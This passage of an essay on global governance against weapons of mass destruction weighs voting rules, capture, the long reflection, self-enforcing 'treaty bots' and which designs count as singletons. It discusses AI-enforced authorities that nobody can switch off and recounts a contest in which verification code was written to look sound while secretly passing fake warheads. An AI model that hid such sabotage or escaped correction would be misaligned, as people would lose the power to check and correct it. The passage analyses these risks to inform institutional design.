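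0.2*s* + 0.00032(1 − *s*)

| Chance that all five vote as one | Harmful change passes | Needed change passes | At least one harmful change in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% | 59% | 27% |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 59% | 41% |
| 1% | 0.23% | 59% | 90% |
| 5% | 1.0% | 61% | Practically certain |
| 100% | 20% | 90% | Practically certain |

If the bodies vote as one on only one proposal in twenty (*s* = 5 per cent), harmful changes become about 32 times more likely to pass, while needed ones become only slightly more likely. Adding more bodies would not help much, because the chance of a harmful change passing would still be at least 1 per cent with a hundred of them. The founders would do better to make the existing bodies more independent, for example by giving them different electorates, sources of information and software suppliers. They could also require a second vote ten years after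 the first, by which time a panic should have passed.

Capture is a different problem, because somebody who controls one of the five bodies can decide its every vote. Under a unanimity rule, he has only a 0.16 per cent chance of passing a harmful change, but he can block every reform for as long as he holds that body. If four approvals were enough, a needed reform would have a 66 per cent chance of passing without his vote, but his harmful proposals would pass 2.7 per cent of the time. Unanimity is therefore a good rule while the authority is sound but a very bad one after partial capture. Surveillance of officials raised the same conflict between preventing capture and recovering from it.

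### Stability with a way to change course

The founders could permanently set the procedure for changing the authority and leave its policies open. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden and colleagues give the example of an institution whose permanent goal is that people make major decisions democratically. They think some such stability may be crucial for liberal democracy to survive in the long run.

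Machines like those in the AGI-enforced constitution could protect elections and leave voters to decide what to forbid. This would address the danger that the authority preserves its founders' mistakes. For example, if the founders had permitted torture, a later generation could vote to ban it.

But voters who can correct the authority can also abolish it too early. If they hold a referendum every twenty years on whether to keep it, and each has a 2 per cent chance of ending it, there is a 64 per cent chance that they will end it within a thousand years. They might well do so after a long calm, while the dangerous knowledge still exists. The founders could make abolition harder than ordinary reform, but that would also make a bad regime harder to abolish.

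Who can vote would also matter. If digital minds can vote and copy themselves, a faction might win an election by making eight billion copies of one supporter. A captor who could design the next generation would not need to rig the vote, because they could design voters who support them. The founders would therefore have to make some rules about who counts as a voter permanent, and those rules could also be mistaken. For example, they might exclude digital minds entirely, which later generations might regard as a terrible injustice they had no power to correct.

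Moral reflection is another possible way to change course. In *The Precipice*, Ord proposes that humanity first reduce existential risk to a low level and keep it there. People would then spend a long time, perhaps centuries, working out what kind of future is best before doing anything irreversible to bring it about. He calls this period the *long reflection*. It could give the authority the more modest purpose of keeping people safe and their options open until they know what they want.

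The proposal depends on somebody deciding when the reflection is over. If the authority decides, its leaders can stay in power by declaring that important questions remain, which will always be true in philosophy. A fixed date would prevent this but might end the debate too soon. If the reflection ends when nearly everyone agrees, a ruler could produce agreement by silencing dissenters. Hanson's doubts about any central power strong enough to protect such a debate suggest this risk.

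A safer arrangement might avoid committing the whole world to one outcome. People could adopt moral conclusions one at a time, start with those that are easiest to reverse, and keep a few communities that live by other ideas. If moral opinion later changed, some communities would not have acted on the earlier view. This would do little for choices that affect everyone, such as whether to send copies of the authority to other stars.

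### Treaties that enforce themselves

All these designs try to make a central authority safer. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, MacAskill's co-author Guive Assadi considers two ways of doing without one. He mainly worries about an *evolutionary future*, in which competition pushes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. The rise of farming may be an example. Early farmers were less well nourished and more diseased than hunter-gatherers, but they took the land because there were more of them.

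A world government could prevent such a future by banning practices that give a competitive advantage but make life worse. Assadi thinks strong coordination among many independent actors might also prevent it. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences and divided the sea into numbered spots. They drew lots for their first spots and moved along by one each day. They enforced these rules themselves. States later limited the chemicals that damage the ozone layer without a world government.

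Coordinating like this is much harder against a cheap weapon of mass destruction. A fisher in Alanya could see another boat in his spot, and he lost one day's catch if someone cheated. A pathogen can be invisible to everyone but its maker, and the first sign of cheating could be an epidemic. States would therefore still have to police their own people, and a treaty would have to make sure every state did.

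One obstacle to such treaties, even for rational states, is that they often cannot prove their military capabilities without weakening themselves. The United States, for example, might find it hard to prove that its missiles would survive a surprise attack without revealing how to destroy them. Assadi suggests that *zero-knowledge proofs*, cryptographic methods of proving that a claim is true without disclosing anything else, might one day help. If they worked for weapons, they could ease the conflict between inspection and secrecy that helped defeat the Baruch Plan.

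The other obstacle is commitment. Suppose two countries agree that one of them has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, and divide the disputed territory 60 to 40 instead of fighting. The stronger country may then use its gains to demand more. Jon Hovi and collaborators suggest that countries sign environmental treaties only after placing large sums in *escrow*, with a third party that keeps the money of any country that cheats. Assadi thinks this could work for peace treaties too.

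If a state would gain *G* by cheating, and others would catch it with probability *d*, a deposit of more than *G*/*d* that it would forfeit if caught should deter it. For a gain of $10 billion and a one in five chance of detection, the deposit would have to be over $50 billion. No deposit would be large enough to deter a state that could gain control of the world, and deposits would not deter a lone terrorist, who has not paid one. Whoever held the money would also be a target for bribery or capture.

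Rivals could go further and jointly build *treaty bots*, machines that enforce an agreement even after one side wants to leave it. Each side would have to be sure that the other had not sabotaged the design, and a 2015 programming competition showed how hard that could be. Entrants had to write software for checking that a country was really dismantling nuclear warheads. The code had to look sound to experts who read it, but secretly approve fake warheads. The winning program changed how much of the data it analysed, so an object with very little nuclear material could pass as a real warhead. A country could then have received credit for destroying weapons it still had.

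Assadi reports a suggestion that a programming language allowing mathematical checks might have defeated this trick, though people could still misread what the software was supposed to do. The competition shows that expert inspection is weak protection against a determined rival, though not that honest treaty bots are impossible. A treaty meant to last for centuries would also give people that long to find and exploit a hidden flaw.

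Machines that nobody could switch off would solve the commitment problem, but nobody could correct the treaty if it turned out to be wrong. If the signatories could switch the machines off by unanimous agreement, they could correct a mistake that everyone recognized, but any state that benefited from the mistake could refuse. That state would be in the position of the captor with one vote out of five.

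### Better defences

Assadi's other alternative is defence dominance, which would let groups live as they like without fear of more aggressive neighbours. Hunter-gatherers in the Andaman Islands, for example, kept their way of life partly because for a long time farmers had no ships that could reach them.

This would protect people from conquest, which is closer to Assadi's concern than to Bostrom's. But it could make weapons harder to suppress, because a well-defended country could ignore demands to close its laboratories. Bostrom's problem calls for defences against the weapons themselves, such as vaccines and better protective equipment. Nobody can use a stock of vaccines to rule the world, though someone who controlled the only supply could demand a lot in exchange for it.

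Defences would probably reduce the authority's work without ending it. If science produces ten types of easy weapon, and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of an affordable defence, an average of two will have no such defence. The chance that all ten will have one is 11 per cent. But an authority with two weapons to suppress would need fewer inspectors and powers than one with ten, and would be less attractive to anyone who wanted to seize it. Work on defences is therefore useful even to people who think an authority is unavoidable.

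Assadi also gives a method for estimating how much the alternatives help against an evolutionary future. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that no world government arises, a 60 per cent chance that strong coordination then fails too, and a 50 per cent chance that defence has no strong advantage if both are absent. If avoiding an evolutionary future requires at least one of these three (world government, strong coordination or a strong defensive advantage), the chance of such a future is at least 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 21 per cent. It could be higher, because a world government might arise and still fail to prevent one. Assadi doesn't endorse particular numbers, but notes that promoting coordination between states may be more promising than promoting world government, which increases the risk of global tyranny.

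### Which of these are singletons

Whether an agency fits Bostrom's definition depends on how much it controls and whether anyone could challenge it. The definition leaves the agency's form largely open, so an agency could fit it without being called a "world government."

| Design | Is it a singleton? |
|---|---|
| Baruch's authority | No, because a great power could defy it |
| AI Nanny | Yes, until it hands over control |
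| Union of states that can resist the centre | Probably not, if members can leave by force |
| Treaty enforced by machines | Yes, if the machines can defeat any challenger and control enough of what states do |
| Independent states with strong defences | No, because none can control the others |

Bostrom and van der Merwe also count very robust cooperation between states as a form of world authority, but Assadi finds the boundary between one state and many unclear. For example, he can't tell which the United States was from 1781 to 1789, when it was a loose confederation.

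The same treaty could therefore gradually become a singleton. At first its members might be able to leave, but as they disarmed and the enforcement machines improved, leaving would become impossible, perhaps without anyone deciding that it should. People who chose a treaty because they feared a world government could end up subject to the powers they feared, without the elections or courts that founders of a government might have included. Such a treaty would need rules from the start for dividing and ending its powers.

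A singleton can be correctable in principle, because a lawful vote to reform or dissolve it could count as its own decision rather than a threat to its supremacy. But somebody has to judge which votes are lawful. Someone who gained control of the courts or the machines that interpret the charter could treat a lawful vote to remove him as a rebellion, and the authority would have enough power to suppress it.
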